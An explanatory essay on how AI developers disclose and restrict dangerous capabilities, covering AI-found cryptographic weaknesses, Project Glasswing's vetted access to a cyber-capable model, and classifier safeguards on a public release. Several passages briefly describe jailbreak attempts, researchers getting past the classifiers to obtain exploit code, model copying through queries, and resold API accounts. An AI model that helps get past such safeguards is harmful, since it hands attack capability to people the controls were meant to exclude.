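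Shevlane and Dafoe also rejected a common defence of publishing, that another group will soon publish the same thing. They argued that researchers should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If every laboratory assumes that its own paper makes no difference, they will all publish, and together their papers may help attackers a great deal. They did consider the chance that attackers would make the discovery themselves, and excluded only the expected choices of other researchers, because those researchers face the same decision.

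This is a good reply to a field that can agree on a rule, but it is less help to a laboratory whose rivals do not intend to follow one. Waiting puts that laboratory at a disadvantage and may gain defenders only a few weeks. Shevlane and Dafoe recognised that the field would need a legitimate and effective way of setting such norms, but they did not design one.

### Anthropic's lattice-cryptography results

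In 2026 AI models began to find weaknesses in cryptography, which brought the comparison with computer security back to its original subject. Large quantum computers could break much of the encryption now in use, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has chosen replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography. Some of the main ones rely on mathematical structures called lattices.

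Anthropic first published results of this kind in July, when *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reported improved attacks on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher, and on HAWK, a candidate for a future NIST digital signature standard. Neither result affected any system in use. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026), Anthropic had outside academics check the work, sent advance copies to government and industry partners, and coordinated the announcement with HAWK's developers. This was nearly traditional responsible disclosure, with identifiable people to warn and no users in immediate danger.

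The results that Anthropic published on 30 November concerned lattice cryptography more broadly. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reported that they came from unreleased Claude models. They included a theoretical attack that would need a quantum computer. Two weeks earlier, on 16 November, Anthropic had shown the results to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which researchers had formed to assess advances in code-breaking. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reported that the group's launch coincided with online rumours of an AI breakthrough. Anthropic then released the mathematics to everyone, including the attack, and CIRG published its assessment the same day.

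The new method of attacking lattice cryptography was of no use to attackers at the time. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that the method needed vastly more computation to break NIST's current lattice standards than the best older attacks, which were themselves far from practical. Even 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of the standards. The result mattered because it showed that enlarging these systems in a certain way would add less security than cryptographers had believed. CIRG expected someone to improve the attack soon, but did not know whether improvements would make any practical system easier to break.

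It is harder to judge whether attackers would have found the method anyway. OpenAI had recently and separately discovered another line of attack on similar lattices, so Anthropic was not alone in making progress. A state with capable models might have reached the same result, while an ordinary criminal would have had neither the expertise nor any use for it.

Defenders had more to gain. CIRG advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources. It also recommended using the highest security level each application can support, combining schemes based on different mathematics, and designing systems so that engineers can replace one scheme quickly. Anthropic also reported finding no better attack on the mainstream systems that use lattices without special structure, and some of its results strengthened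 the theory behind them. Defenders can use that information to choose a backup, and disclosing the attack alone would not have provided it.

On 3 December NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It urged organisations to speed up their planned transition, starting with high-risk and critical systems.

Publication looks like the right choice by Shevlane and Dafoe's factors. A fix exists but spreads slowly, which would normally favour restraint. NIST had spent nearly a decade evaluating replacement algorithms, which organisations then have to install. But attackers would also have to wait, since they lacked both a practical version of the attack and a quantum computer to run it on. Early publication therefore gives defenders years of notice with little immediate risk. Two weeks of private review gave CIRG enough time to check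 the claims and prepare advice, but was far too short to replace a standard.

### The findings that stayed secret

That week, on 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US eavesdropping and code-breaking agency, and two other US government bodies said that AI companies had reported different findings, which affected some cryptographic systems already in use. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, the officials said these did "not present an immediate and widespread threat".

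Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies had promptly told the US government. They restricted access to the findings and declined to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

The case for secrecy is stronger here because the affected systems are in use. The post-quantum standards offer a fix because they rely on different mathematics, but installing them takes a long time. Anthropic and OpenAI, who know the weaknesses, were rushing to move their own systems and still expected to need until the first half of 2027. Publishing after a month's delay, as Gokaslan had in mind, would leave almost everyone exposed. The companies and the government therefore tried to warn people to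 replace the old cryptography without telling them how to break it.

A warning without details can also do harm. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complained that the government had not named the affected algorithms and that the experts who knew were, as he understood it, sworn to secrecy. He feared that frightened organisations would rush the migration, which could cost more than a planned one and take important systems down. Outsiders were also trying to work out the secret, and one respected programmer inferred what the discovery might be from the algorithms the NSA's guidance singled out. Advice specific enough to help defenders may also show a capable attacker where to look.

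Responsible disclosure normally assumes that whoever receives the warning wants to fix the flaw. The NSA helps protect government systems, but it also breaks codes, so an undisclosed weakness can be valuable to it. According to The Jerusalem Post, two unnamed people said that the agency was considering whether to require a "first look" at significant AI findings in code-breaking. It was also considering security clearances for sensitive work and limits on what commercial AI users could do. Soghoian wanted the government to brief cryptographers, let them speak publicly, and have NIST rather than the NSA speak for it.

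The same two people said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide how such work proceeds and who sees the results. But Anthropic and OpenAI, in their joint statement, endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If she is right, a long pause could leave defenders knowing less than their attackers. Reuters could not determine whether the NSA's proposals would become formal requirements. Mandatory clearances would be the strictest US restriction on cryptographic technology since the failed controls of the 1990s.

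## Central access and sharing with trusted parties

Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about the weaknesses they had found in current cryptography and kept the details from almost everyone else. Brundage and colleagues had considered two ways of making such selective access routine. In central access licensing, a provider runs an AI system on its own computers and lets customers use it under certain conditions. In trusted sharing, researchers give a sensitive result only to people and organisations that meet set criteria.

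Companies were already selling centrally hosted services such as image recognition in 2018. A customer submits a picture and gets an answer without seeing the code. The provider can forbid malicious use in its terms, which gives it clear legal grounds to act against abusers, and it can limit how fast anyone uses the service. Brundage and colleagues thought such limits could make automated spear phishing uneconomical. They compared this with early proposals to deter spam by making the sender's computer do a small amount of work for every email, which is negligible for one message but adds up over a million.

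The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence suggested modelling trusted sharing on the centres through which companies share information about cyberattacks. For example, only trusted organisations would be able to use AI that finds software flaws. Members of the group might have to show that they had good security routines, or agree to random inspections by other members or an outside agency. They could study a hazardous capability together, and publish it if they concluded that wider release would do no harm.

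Brundage and colleagues also raised objections to central access. An attacker can send the service many queries and use the answers to build a copy of the model. Honest researchers lose the chance to examine the technology. The provider gains power, which its managers or a rogue employee could abuse, for instance by hiding a backdoor in a model that customers rely on. Some participants in the 2017 workshop considered this concentration of power the biggest threat from AI. Brundage and colleagues also asked how long a central service could hold back a capability as computing got cheaper and more people learned to build AI systems themselves. They still expected developers and regulators to limit access more often as the dangers became apparent, but doubted that restricting code could fully work by itself.

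### From GPT-3 to Stable Diffusion

In 2020, OpenAI adopted central access for GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. Customers used the model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another, while OpenAI kept the weights. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) noted that outsiders used the original service to work out the sizes of the GPT-3 models, even though it only answered queries. In 2022, Toby Shevlane, who had co-written the study of the offense-defense balance, popularised the term "structured access" for arrangements that let people use a system while the developer controls how they use it.

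Solaiman had been first author on OpenAI's account of the GPT-2 release. By 2023 she worked at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. She described six levels of access: fully closed, staged release, use through a website or app, use through an API, downloadable, and fully open. An API lets researchers study a model while the provider tracks what they do. A downloadable model allows more thorough research, but users can remove its safety controls.

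Solaiman found that, among systems publicised between 2018 and 2022, the more powerful language models tended to be closed, especially those from large companies. Groups founded to promote openness built most of the fully open ones.

In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days. Solaiman also warned that approved users might share their passwords or pass weights to strangers. She still thought selective access was worthwhile because it creates some barriers.

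### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. The model was general-purpose, but its programming skill made it very good at finding software flaws and writing exploits, programs that take advantage of them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes several of its discoveries. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

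Anthropic had no safeguards that could reliably stop the public from using Mythos Preview for attacks. It also expected other developers to build similarly capable models soon, and some of those developers might not be careful about who used them. It therefore gave Mythos Preview to defenders first, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools.

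The launch partners were 11 outside organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. They could use it to search their own code and open-source code for flaws, and to test systems by simulating attacks. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Partners were to share what they learned with one another as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

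Glasswing combined the two 2018 ideas. Anthropic selected the users, who reached the model through cloud services and never received its weights. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) made access conditional on meeting the company's security requirements. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic announced nothing like the mutual inspections that Brundage and colleagues had imagined, but it suggested that an independent body might eventually be better placed to do such work.

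On 22 May Anthropic reported that its partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which produced 6,202 reports of serious flaws. Reviewers, most of them from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated.

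Repairs went much more slowly. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Most of the reports were recent, so more patches were probably on the way. But a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Customers using a public model, Claude Opus 4.7, had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were fixing their own code and did not have to wait for volunteers. Restricting a model gives defenders time, but here they had too few people to write and check patches. Anthropic later set up a fund with $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers, described in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

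### How large the advance was

Because Anthropic decided who could use Mythos Preview, most people had to trust the company's account of the model. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted a sceptic who thought the model "smells overhyped" and complained that outsiders could not evaluate it. Some outsiders did test it, including the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which reported a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

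*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence and treated finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills. For exploitation, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead of the same trend. Some people had thought the two models were equal because they looked at an earlier version of Mythos Preview, or at tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

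The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. But Glasswing also paid for a great deal of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered.

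This supports restricting the model, because an attacker needs a working exploit, while a defender can often repair a flaw without one. Mythos Preview was furthest ahead of public models at producing working exploits, so defenders who had to use public models lost less than attackers did. They still lost a way to show that a flaw was real by exploiting it, at a time when maintainers were already struggling with bad reports.

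### The release of Claude Fable 5

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer did either. A week later it released Claude Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model. Anthropic said it had been improving its safeguards for months and now judged them robust enough.

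Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which went to Glasswing partners without the cybersecurity safeguards. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers check for requests related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. When they detect one, a less capable model answers instead and the user is told. The same happens when someone seems to be collecting answers to train a rival model, a kind of copying that worried Brundage and colleagues. Anthropic also keeps all traffic for 30 days to investigate attacks spread over many requests.

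Outsiders paid by Anthropic spent over 1,000 hours looking for a "universal jailbreak", a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden tasks, and found none. AISI made some progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic had deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too. The classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but a biologist could expect the weaker model to answer most questions about their work. The 2018 objection about honest researchers therefore still applies, although Anthropic planned to give some of them a version without the biology safeguards.

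On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the order gave no specific details of the security concern, and argues that a narrow bypass should not be grounds for recalling a model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration.

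The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also stopped more harmless requests. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said the government had worked with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

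Central access let Anthropic change the safeguards for every user within weeks, which no developer can do once people have downloaded a model. It also let one government shut out customers worldwide in an evening. Brundage and colleagues had worried mainly about abuse by the provider or its staff, but customers also depend on the government that regulates the provider.

### The case for open weights

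A hospital or a foreign government has good reason to want a model it can run on its own computers, because nobody can withdraw it. Solaiman argued more broadly in 2023 that open models keep a few rich companies from controlling the technology and let people outside those companies study its faults.

Vetting also reaches few of the people who need help. Glasswing had about 200 members after its June expansion, while Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Open models can do part of this work. Epoch AI cited a claim by the start-up AISLE that even some small ones could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, and noted that many defenders can search at once. But recognising a flaw in code that someone has already singled out is easier than finding it in a large program, so the claim does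 not show that small models can replace Mythos Preview.

AISI stressed that a developer cannot take back a dangerous model after releasing its weights. Open models have trailed closed ones in cyber capability, and AISI called this gap "preparation time" for defenders who have access to the best closed systems. Releasing weights is therefore easiest to justify when a capability is already widespread, and much harder to justify when the ability to write exploits is new and maintainers still have hundreds of serious flaws to patch.

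### Whether outsiders can catch up

In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and rivals seem to have kept to that schedule. On CyScenarioBench, a test of complete attacks, Epoch recorded 29.2% for Mythos Preview. By November Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page listed 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber and 76.3% for Anthropic's newest restricted model. The comparison is rough because the two companies' November scores come from different tasks, but one laboratory's restriction could not hold back the capability for long.

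Most attackers were never likely to build such a model themselves. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had forecast that all attackers except the most capable states would use or adapt commercial and open-source models. For some months there was little sign of the expected wave of attacks. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported in September that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, without a comparable rise in attacks.

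That changed in the autumn. On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used software designed for red teaming and "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and gained no ability that a typical attacker lacked.

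These attacks show that limiting access to the best models does little to protect an organisation that has neglected basic security. The attackers did not need a model as good as Mythos Preview, so the attacks are not evidence that open models had caught up with it. The NCSC's findings suggest that, of the measures Brundage and colleagues had hoped would hold off less capable attackers, making systems more secure matters most against such attacks.

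The resellers show that a provider may check a customer carefully and still have a stranger use the account, as Solaiman had warned. Fable 5's classifiers would still inspect the stranger's requests, but a stolen account in a programme for vetted users is more dangerous because Anthropic has removed some of the safeguards there. In October Anthropic opened an expanded verification programme with three levels of access, to which security teams can apply. Admitting more teams helps more defenders but also gives attackers more accounts to steal or buy.
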